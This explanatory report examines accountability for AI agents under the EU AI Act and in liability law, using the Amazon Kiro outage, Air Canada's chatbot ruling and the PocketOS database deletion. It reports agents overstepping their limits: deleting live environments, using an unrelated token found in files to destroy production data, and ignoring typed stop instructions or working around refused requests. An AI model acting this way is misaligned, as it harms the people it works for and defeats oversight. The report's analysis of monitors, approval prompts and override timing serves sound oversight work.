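The AI Act does not define "AI agent", but the European Commission considers agents covered, according to the law firm ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), which calls agents "brokers" and the Act "RIA". Agents typically combine a general-purpose model with some kind of interface, which is enough to make them AI systems under the Act.

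The EU AI Act creates few duties for a deployer unless its system is high-risk, because the rules on logs, human oversight and deployers' conduct apply only to high-risk systems. Some AI systems are high-risk because they are products, or parts of products, that already need an outside safety assessment. For most office agents, the relevant test is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas that include employment, essential services and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for consultation, treat the list as exhaustive. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

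If the contractor were in Ireland, its invoice agents would not be high-risk under the EU AI Act, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not cover paying suppliers. The theft would not change this, since the category depends on a system's purpose, not on how much money it loses. The furniture retailer's refund agent would not be high-risk either, even though it wronged 400 people.

If the contractor buys another agent to read applications for site jobs and rank the applicants, that agent is high-risk. The European Commission gives almost the same example, a tool that scores CVs and presents recruiters with a "top 5". Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. Recruiters can override the tool in the Commission's example, but its scores are still a primary input to their decision.

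In one of Singapore's case studies, the recruitment software company X0PA describes a similar product, in which agents score and rank candidates while people approve the shortlist and the final choice. IMDA's framework presents this as an example of good oversight. Under the Commission's draft, the system would probably be high-risk, and human approval would meet only part of the law's requirements.

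A provider can exempt a listed system if it does a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people. An agent that only schedules interviews qualifies. The European Commission would judge linked agents as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a company could not exempt its recruitment system by splitting the work among linked agents with narrow tasks.

General office agents are harder to classify. A system's intended purpose depends on what the provider says about it in instructions, contracts and advertising. If the provider sells an agent as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat it as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. On this reading, the contractor could be deploying a high-risk system even if it uses the agent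 only to pay invoices. That seems odd, and few deployers would expect it.

A deployer can also make a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose. If the contractor takes an agent sold only for invoices and uses it to rank applicants, the contractor may take on the provider's duties.

### Logs, oversight and the person with authority

The duties for the ranking agent begin with the provider. Article 12 requires the provider to build the system so that it automatically records events throughout its life. The records must help people notice when the system poses a risk or has changed substantially, and let the deployer monitor it. Article 12 does not define what counts as an event for an agent. One provider might log each applicant's score, while another might log every document the agent read and every tool it called.

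Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Article 26 gives deployers a parallel duty, also only "to the extent such logs are under their control", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*.

If the contractor's supplier holds all the logs, the supplier has to keep them and the contractor may have nothing to keep. Vordan would call this a structural gap, but it is lawful under this duty. Keeping logs for six months would have been enough for the stolen payment, which was discovered after six weeks. It may be too short for a rejected applicant, who might learn only after a year that the agent had marked down everyone over fifty. Neither article requires logs to be tamper-evident.

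Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that lets people oversee the system while it is in use. The provider builds in oversight measures or tells the deployer what to set up. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, spot signs that it is going wrong, and stay alert to automation bias. The overseer must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to stop the system.

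These powers work better for a system that only ranks applicants, since a recruiter can ignore the ranking, than for an agent that acts on it. If the agent has already sent 200 rejection emails, the recruiter can stop it and send corrections, but some of the applicants will have taken other jobs. Apart from a special rule for biometric identification, Article 14 does not require the system to wait for anyone's approval. But oversight must match the system's risk and autonomy, so an authority might conclude that some agents need an approval checkpoint. IMDA's voluntary guidance is much clearer about approval checkpoints.

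Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority is the most demanding of these requirements. A human resources assistant who needs a director's permission to press the stop button lacks that authority.

The contractor must also monitor the agent. If it has reason to think the agent poses a risk, the contractor must stop using the agent and tell the provider and the national authority. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority. If it cannot reach the provider, it reports directly to the authority, according to VDE, a German engineering association. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory ranking could be one.

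The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that employers who use such a system at work must tell workers and their representatives, and that deployers must tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. Banks and insurers meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that EU financial law already sets for them.

Under the Act, a national authority can question and penalise the contractor. This provides the forum that Vordan's conditions lack, but only for the ranking agent, so the scaffolder that never received its £18,000 cannot use it.

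### A deadline that moved

The duties for uses listed in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products were postponed by a year, to 2 August 2028. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments came into force on 27 July 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same start dates for the deployer's duties.

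So an employer that ranks applicants with an agent does not yet have to keep the logs or assign the overseers described above, although discrimination and data-protection law already apply. Some employers will have even longer, because the Act exempts most high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date until their design changes significantly. The exemption will be hard to apply to agents, because a provider can replace the model behind a product without changing anything the customer sees.

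The Commission has given little guidance on agents so far. Answering the question *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*, it calls its regulatory considerations "only preliminary at this stage". It says that autonomy and tool use can help determine whether a model poses systemic risk, but the resulting duties fall on the model's provider. The Commission's final transparency guidelines also mention agents, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*. In the draft on classification, the Commission promises separate guidelines on deployers' duties. Deployers will need these most, to learn what counts as adequate oversight when an agent makes, for example, forty decisions a minute.

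### What would count as proof

IMDA's framework has no certification or inspection, so a company can say it follows the framework without having to prove it. It could meet much of the text with a table of responsibilities, a list of checkpoints, some training slides and a notice to users. Dayos, for example, could describe its tiers on a slide without building them into its software.

But IMDA also recommends tests that no document can replace. It advises deployers of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, to attempt forbidden actions and see whether the restrictions hold. Knovel, a consultancy, ran similar tests for the property company City Developments, whose staff use an agent to look up business information. Knovel logged in through seven accounts with different access rights and asked about four areas of the business. It approached the forbidden areas indirectly, over several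 questions, and compared the answers with those that authorised users got. A company that claims its staff can see only the data they are entitled to should be able to produce results like these.

EU authorities can demand proof, but a provider may be able to avoid giving it. A provider that concludes its system does only a narrow task can exempt it from high-risk status on its own assessment, subject to the authority's supervision. The deployer then owes none of the high-risk duties unless someone checks that assessment and finds it wrong.

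Where the duties do apply, some are easy to meet on paper. The contractor can appoint its human resources manager as overseer, send her on a course and file the certificate. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written for privacy professionals, also calls for a named reviewer with the power to decide, a clear trigger for stepping in, a route for escalation, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. If a new system has not behaved abnormally yet, the contractor can run a drill by feeding the agent a faulty ranking rule and timing how long the manager takes to notice and stop the agent.

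A logging requirement is harder to meet with paperwork alone, though a retention policy can make it look as if logs exist. IAPP reports that most mid-sized companies have such policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover the AI system in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the records. An authority could check this in an afternoon by picking an applicant whom the contractor rejected five months ago and asking for the agent's ranking, the material it was based on, and the name of the person who reviewed it.

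## Who answers for an agent, in the Amazon Kiro outage and the Air Canada ruling

A reviewer's name on a record shows who looked at an agent's work, but someone else may have decided what the agent was able to do. Amazon faced this problem in public after an interruption at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in December 2025. For customers, the simpler question is whether the company will answer for its software at all. A Canadian tribunal addressed that question in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice.

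### What happened to AWS Cost Explorer

Kiro is Amazon's coding agent. Engineers tell it what they want, and it can write the code and change live systems. Amazon launched it in July 2025, uses it internally and sells it by subscription.

On 19 February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro make changes to a customer-facing system in mid-December. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" the service ran on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

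Amazon published a reply the next day, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the outage had affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. The region was one of two in mainland China, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

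| | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What Kiro did | Deleted and recreated the environment | No comment on the deletion |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Cause | Engineers let the agent work without intervening | An engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and the involvement of AI was "a coincidence" |
| Second incident | An outage involving Amazon Q Developer, another of its coding tools | "Entirely false" that a second event affected AWS |

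TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. It probably happened, since Amazon had strong reason to deny a false report, but the public evidence is still limited to what a few anonymous people told one newspaper.

The dispute about a second incident may be partly about wording. Amazon also said the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", which suggests that something went wrong, perhaps on an internal system. AWS used the plural when it told The Decoder it had added safeguards "following these events".

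### Why both accounts can be true

On AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. If the engineer's role allowed deleting the environment, Kiro could delete it too. The role determined how much damage Kiro could do, and Kiro, if the report is right, chose the action that caused the interruption. Either a narrower role or a more cautious agent would have prevented it.

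Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. The permissions would have allowed that, but Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* responds that a person could have made the same mistake but didn't. Engineers often have more access than they need, which is tolerable partly because they know what deleting an underlying system does to a service. An agent with the same access can't be relied on to be as careful. A company that lets an agent use a human's role is therefore making a decision about AI, even if the fault later shows up in the access settings.

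Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To support that, it would need to compare failures per thousand changes, and the damage each failure did, with and without agents, but it gave no such figures.

Amazon also says in its defence that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts, but it did not say whether Kiro asked this time. The engineer may have switched the requests off, approved the deletion without understanding it, or approved something vaguer that Kiro interpreted as including a deletion. The engineer has the most to explain in the first case, but the team that designed the requests has as much to explain in the other two.

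### Who should have answered

The engineer let Kiro work on a live system and should explain that decision, but may not have known how much their role allowed. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected", but didn't say who had expected narrower ones. If it was the engineer, "user error" is a poor description of the problem, because the engineer had been given the wrong role.

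Whoever owns that role should answer for how much access it grants, but the owner may never have known that agents were using it. A role that was acceptable for an experienced engineer can become dangerous when an agent starts using it, even if nobody changes its settings.

The team that builds Kiro could have made it stop before deleting any live environment, whatever the user's settings. AWS says Kiro "puts developers in control", because users configure which actions it may take. This is a reasonable way to design a tool for professionals, but it also leaves the user with the blame. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial interest in an explanation that clears the product, though that explanation may still be correct.

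Amazon's leadership had urged staff to use the tool, set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* and Osmonbekov's *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (2026) report that some employees later set agents to work on pointless tasks to climb an internal ranking called Kirorank, which Amazon closed in May 2026. In October Amazon told its engineers that work which does not benefit from AI is "a finding, not a failing". Its managers may still compare the heaviest and lightest users on their teams.

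Nothing public shows that the 80% goal influenced the engineer in December. But managers who want nearly everyone to use an agent every week should first check what the agent can do with those users' permissions. One senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

The person with the most to explain is whoever decided that Kiro could work on live systems with an operator's permissions and no second approval. The Financial Times reported that the engineers in both incidents needed no second approval, although AWS would normally require one. If so, this was probably a general arrangement rather than one engineer's mistake. Perhaps nobody decided this, and engineers started using Kiro under existing roles. In that case, a senior executive should explain why the company didn't require anyone to make the decision.

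### Does the engineer fit the "moral crumple zone"?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator, however, protects the technology rather than a person, because the blame stops at the nearest human, who had little control over the system.

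One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close. Much of the blame went to the operators, who had relied on that light.

The AWS engineer fits this description only in part. Someone chose to let Kiro work alone, and so had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island had over their valve. Amazon also named nobody and announced no punishment. It changed its procedures, which it probably wouldn't have done if it thought one careless person was the whole problem. But its public explanation fits the description, because "user error" draws attention to the engineer and away from the people who wrote the role, designed the tool and set the target.

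An incident in March 2026 fits better. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon's retail website had four serious failures in a week, including six hours when shoppers could not check out. Amazon says that only one of the failures involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this user error, but conceded that its own systems had let the error spread further than it should have. The engineer may have been careless to trust the advice, but the people responsible for the tool and the wiki had at least as good a chance of preventing the failure.

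Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, gave a good argument against ending an inquiry at user error. At an AWS conference in December 2025, he told developers that the work belongs to them and not to the tool, so they cannot blame AI when its code breaks the rules (大谷, 2026, *ありがとうヴァーナー 「自らの仕事に誇りを持て」は働くすべての人に向けたエール*, in Japanese). Taken alone, this would turn every developer into a crumple zone that absorbs the blame for the system's failures.

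But in the same speech, he said that good intentions change nothing without a mechanism behind them. His example was a table that Amazon's customers kept returning because the seller packed it badly. Everyone involved meant well, but the returns continued until Amazon introduced a button that made a faulty product unavailable. By this reasoning, telling engineers to be careful with Kiro changes nothing without a mechanism, such as a role without permission to delete a live environment.

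### What Amazon changed

After the December interruption, AWS introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live systems that customers use. It also added staff training and other safeguards that it did not list. The Stack noted that Amazon had not said who counts as a peer, or whether the review requirement covers an agent's access.

The second omission is serious because a review of access doesn't cover each action taken with it. If a colleague approves an engineer's access in the morning and an agent uses it to delete something in the afternoon, nobody has reviewed the deletion. Amazon could clear this up by saying whether a second person must now approve a destructive command before an agent runs it.

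The reports about the retail site conflict. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, citing the Financial Times, reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies adding approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a temporary programme of "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 critical systems. The denial and the programme are compatible if the extra checks apply whether or not AI helped write the change.

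A sign-off rule can also create a new crumple zone by making engineers answer for code they don't understand. Vogels warned that AI writes code faster than people can understand it, and a senior engineer who has to approve forty changes a day will not understand them all. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a tool for checking code. In it, 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it.

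One of Amazon's own teams has a better arrangement for its agent. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (2026), Somarouthu describes an agent that investigates alarms in the service behind Kiro. It has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts, so it could misdiagnose a fault but could not delete the environment. It logs every step, and a person must review any repair it drafts.

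Amazon reviews such failures internally through a process called Correction of Error. Outsiders seldom see the results, since by The Stack's count only about one incident a year gets a full public post-mortem. The reviewers, in turn, can judge only the account they receive. The Financial Times reported that a document for the March meeting had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The reference may have been wrong, as Amazon's account implies, but the people at the meeting should still have been able to see who removed it and why.

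### Air Canada and its chatbot

A customer doesn't need to know which Amazon engineer owned which role. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, he went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy, on a page linked from the chatbot's answer, was not to give the discount after travel. Moffatt spent about C$1,640 on two tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused to pay the difference, even after an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

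Moffatt took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims of up to C$5,000. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he called that "a remarkable submission". People often repeat his interpretation as the airline's own claim.

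Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that causes a financial loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. The airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It was reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot, because customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. Rivers awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

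The Air Canada ruling does not bind any court, and the airline defended itself poorly. It gave no information about how the chatbot worked and relied on contract terms it did not submit. A company that had tested its chatbot carefully might have had a stronger case that it took reasonable care.

The chatbot also gave only advice, and Moffatt booked the flights himself. An agent that acts could weaken the company's position. If an airline's agent cancels a valid booking, the airline has probably broken its contract, and the passenger usually does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

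In the terms Cooper and colleagues use, Air Canada was liable without being accountable. Moffatt got his money fifteen months after he bought the tickets, but he got no explanation of why the chatbot was wrong, and the tribunal did not need to ask who at the airline was in charge of it.

### Laws that name a defendant in advance

A California statute, AB 316, bars the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This means a company cannot use Matthias's responsibility gap as a legal defence.

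Under AB 316, the injured person still has to prove the case, and the defendant can still argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. Courts will have trouble with foreseeability, because "no reasonable company could have expected the agent to do this" is close to "the agent did it by itself". Staff warnings that such failures were foreseeable would be strong evidence against the company.

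Amazon's explanation that the cause was "user error, not AI error" would also do little to protect the company if a customer sued, since employers are generally liable for mistakes their employees make at work. The customer's contract would probably matter more, because cloud providers usually limit what customers can claim for a service interruption.

Suppliers may have to answer as well. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen candidates. In 2024 a federal judge in California let him argue that Workday was legally the employers' agent because they had delegated the work of rejecting applicants to it. That early ruling allowed the case to continue but did not decide whether the software discriminated.

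The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive helps injured people more than AB 316 does, but it covers fewer kinds of harm. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for damage caused by a defect even if the manufacturer was not careless. It is also liable for defects it introduces later through an update, such as a new model.

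Suppose a software firm sells an agent that tidies up home computers, and the agent deletes a family's photographs. The family pays a specialist €900 to recover them and sues the firm. It cannot see how the agent works, so the Product Liability Directive helps it in two ways:

- **Disclosure of evidence.** Once the family has shown that its claim is plausible, the court can order the firm to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
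- **Presumptions.** If the firm does not hand the evidence over, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It does the same if the agent obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. If the case is still too technical for the family to prove, it may be enough to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The firm can rebut each presumption, but it needs good records of what its agent did. A provider that keeps poor records to avoid handing over anything embarrassing may have no evidence to defend itself with.

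These rules would not cover most of the office agents discussed so far. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property, or the loss of data that they do not use professionally. The scaffolding firm that never received its £18,000 could not claim because it is a company, and the furniture retailer's customers could not because, like Moffatt, they lost only money. The directive is also aimed mainly at manufacturers, so a deployer that only uses another firm's agent is usually not liable under it. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make it easier to sue careless users of AI, but withdrew it in 2025. People harmed by a deployer's agent will therefore often depend on the ordinary law of contract and negligence.

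### How to tell whether an owner is real

A legislature can decide in advance that a company must pay, because the company is easy to identify. It is harder for a legislature to give someone inside the company enough authority to tell a vice-president that an agent has too much access and win the argument. The company has to grant that authority itself, but it may just name someone on a form without granting it.

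A disagreement that an agent's owner won would be good evidence that she has real authority over it. The company might have a dated record that she restricted the agent while the sales team wanted it to keep running, and access logs showing that the restriction held. An owner who has refused nothing in a year may have received only sensible requests. An outsider can check by asking which requests she questioned and what happened next.

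Her powers should also match what she answers for. If she can edit the agent's instructions, but the security department controls its permissions and an executive sets the target for its use, she will have to explain, and take the blame for, failures she could not have prevented. The company can test this by asking her to remove one permission from the live agent that afternoon, then checking whether the agent has lost it. If she has to open a ticket and wait two weeks, someone else is the agent's real owner.

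The person who answers for an agent should know what it can do before it acts. An assessor can ask her to list what the agent can delete, spend and send, then compare her list with the permissions in the system. A few omissions are normal. A forgotten right to delete the live environment is the kind of surprise AWS described as "broader permissions than expected", and it's better to discover it through this check.

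Staff departures are also worth checking. The operations manager at the furniture retailer left in April, and nobody took over her agent. Personnel records will show when each owner left, and the agent's records should show that a successor had accepted it by then or that the agent had stopped. A company could also suspend an agent automatically when its owner's account closes. The suspension would annoy people, but they would notice that the agent had no owner.

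Her pay may be a better guide to her position than her job title. If her bonus depends on how many employees use the agent but not on the harm it causes, she has a reason not to use her powers. A board that wants her to use them should put that in her objectives, question her about the agent, and keep the minutes.

A company could stage most of this by arranging a harmless refusal for the record or coaching the owner before the assessor arrives. The assessor should pick the agent, and preferably also a past failure that the company did not volunteer. She can then ask who explained the failure, who questioned that explanation, and what changed. If the only change was that an engineer received training, the company has probably not yet identified the agent's owner.

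## Stopping an agent in time, from the PocketOS deletion to approval prompts

An owner who can stop an agent also needs enough time to do so. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides software for car-rental firms to manage bookings and payments. Many companies guard against such mistakes by making the agent ask a person for approval first, but in recent experiments people approved a large share of the harmful actions.

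### What happened at PocketOS

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published his account the next day. The database ran on Railway, a cloud provider, and Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gave the company's side a few days later. The two accounts agree on most of the sequence:

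1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database on Railway. Nobody had asked for a deletion.
3. It searched for an API token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.
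4. It sent Railway a single delete command with the token. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production data, and the backups that PocketOS could see disappeared with it.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of. PocketOS restored a backup from three months earlier, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

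Accounts differ on where the agent was working and how much data PocketOS lost. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes an agent working on live infrastructure, while Crane and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry place the task in staging. The task was probably in staging, and the token then gave the agent access to production. Reports of the data loss differ because Crane wrote his post when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. Abdelwahab later wrote that the customer had all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery. Railway keeps separate offsite backups in case of disaster.

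Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers, but Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed. According to Abdelwahab, PocketOS's token had the broadest access available because Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane says nobody at PocketOS knew that a token for web domains could delete a database.

Railway had reason to know about the danger. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained in *Postgress volume lost* that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery period in Railway's documentation covered only deletions made in the dashboard. Railway extended it to API deletions after the PocketOS deletion.

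### Which limits the system enforced

PocketOS had several limits that might have prevented the deletion, but only some of them existed outside a text or somebody's head:

| Limit | What enforced it | What happened on 24 April |
|---|---|---|
| No destructive commands unless the user asks | Nothing; it was an instruction to the agent | The agent ran one anyway |
| The token is for web domains | Nothing; this was only PocketOS's intention | Railway accepted it for a deletion |
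| Staging work stays in staging | Nothing that applied to this token | The agent deleted a production volume |
| Only holders of a valid token can delete | Railway's API | The agent had a valid token |
| Deletions are reversible for 48 hours | Railway's dashboard | The agent used the API instead |

The instruction, as the agent quoted it, also had a gap. It banned destructive git commands, and git tracks versions of code and doesn't manage databases. Any engineer would have understood that the rule also applied to deleting a database. But a company that relies on written rules has to hope the model will extend them sensibly to cases their author never considered.

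Cursor's documentation also describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands affecting production. Crane counts this as a broken promise, but he doesn't say whether PocketOS had switched them on. A deployer should know before an incident whether such guardrails are on for its own agents.

Railway controlled both working limits. A small company can't easily demand changes from its cloud provider, but PocketOS could have searched the agent's files for tokens and tested what each one could do.

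### Why the agent's "confession" proves little

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane treats this as the agent admitting its failure "on the record, in writing".

A language model answers such a question by generating text from the conversation so far, which here included the safety rules, the delete command and the user's question about what went wrong. An apologetic list of broken rules is a likely continuation, whatever actually led the model to produce the command. The model has no record of its reasons beyond any reasoning the software kept in the conversation.

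Logs could confirm parts of the agent's confession, such as that it never opened Railway's documentation and that nobody asked it to delete anything, but they can't confirm that it "guessed". Crane should have used the confession as a list of things to look for in the records.

Anthropic used similar reasoning to build a safety check for its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a second model that decides whether to block an action. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because those might persuade it to make a bad decision.

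Anthropic had also described both parts of the PocketOS failure before it happened. In one of its own incidents, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Anthropic also lists agents that mistake a shared resource for one used only for testing. These cases are more useful to a deployer than one agent's apology because they suggest that the behaviour recurs.

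The confession also leaves out the token's excessive powers and the missing recovery period, although people could have fixed both. Helen Nissenbaum's warning about using the computer as a scapegoat applies even more strongly when the computer itself produces a confession.

### The timing condition

For a person to stop a harm that has already begun, the following has to be true:

*time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is done*

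*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed architecture for controlling agents, uses a similar test when an agent refers an action to a person. The person has to respond within the action's "reversibility window", the period in which someone can still undo it.

At PocketOS this period was nine seconds at most. Suppose the company had an alarm that went off after 2 seconds, and an engineer who needed 30 seconds to understand it and 10 to shut down the agent. She would have finished after 42 seconds, long after the data was gone. Even shutting down the agent in the third second might not have helped, because Railway's server already had the command.

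Training the engineer to react faster would achieve very little here, and giving her more time is far easier. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so with a 48-hour recovery period he would have met the condition with almost two days to spare.

Even 48 hours can be too short. If an agent deletes something at 4 p.m. on a Friday, the deletion becomes permanent at 4 p.m. on Sunday, before the office reopens. PocketOS would have noticed in time because its customers needed their bookings on Saturday, but customers wouldn't call about a missing archive. A deployer should therefore use its slowest plausible response time in the calculation, not its average.

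Harm can also come in stages. A recovery period prevents permanent loss, but the rental firms would still have had no bookings until somebody undid the deletion. A company needs to know how long it can tolerate each stage.

### Four forms of override

**Approval before the act** gives the person as much time as she needs, because the agent has to wait. It is the only form that works for irreversible actions, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger. The pause has to come from software that the agent cannot bypass. Crane wants cloud providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as one sent by text message.

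**Stopping the agent while it acts** suits long jobs. If an agent is sending 5,000 emails and someone notices after the first forty, stopping it prevents most of the damage. But the stop has to cut off the agent's process or its access, because the agent may ignore a typed request. Crane cites a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher whose agent kept deleting emails from her inbox after she told it to stop.

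**Reversal afterwards** relies on recovery periods and backups. The company does not have to predict which action will go wrong, and this would have been the cheapest protection for PocketOS. But the agent's credentials must not give it access to the backups, and reversal works only on things the company controls. The building contractor could have restored a deleted invoice, but could not have reversed the £18,000 payment it had sent to a thief.

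**Withdrawal of permissions** prevents further harmful acts but does nothing about harm already done, and it works only on permissions the company knows about. PocketOS could have withdrawn every credential it had given the agent, and the forgotten token would still have worked. Refusing a single request is weaker still. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee described refusing several requests, after which the agent carried on with a different approach.

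A deployer needs a mixture of these. When an action is both fast and irreversible, a person can intervene only before approving it, so whether the company has an override at all depends on the quality of that approval.

### How often people say yes

Claude Code has traditionally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%.

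People may approve 97% of requests because nearly all of them are harmless, as Anthropic admits most probably are, and not because they have stopped reading. The rate for plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work, so they evidently do push back when they understand the request and their answer affects their project. But approving a plan would not have protected PocketOS, because its agent decided to delete the volume only after running into trouble.

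Many users also turn off some or all approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off. Experienced users do this more often. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. For users with 750 or more sessions, the figure is above 40%, according to jc-aiwiki, a website of notes on AI that summarizes the same Anthropic study.

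Interruptions rise too, from 5% among newer users to about 9% among experienced ones. Experienced users may be stopping the agent when something looks wrong instead of approving its actions in advance. That is sensible for code they can easily restore, but it would not have stopped a deletion that took nine seconds.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* blamed time pressure, fatigue and too much information for their failure to review requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent approve everything automatically, and in 31, the request showed a command without showing its effect. "Run setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything. People were clicking through warnings before they used AI agents. In 2022, a Citigroup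 trader dismissed a list of warnings before a mistaken share sale.

### How many harmful actions people catch

Approval rates from real use cannot show how many harmful actions people miss, because nobody knows how many harmful actions there were. Experimenters solve this by planting a known number of them.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Some of that decline could reflect differences between testers, if those who clicked fastest also saw the most requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

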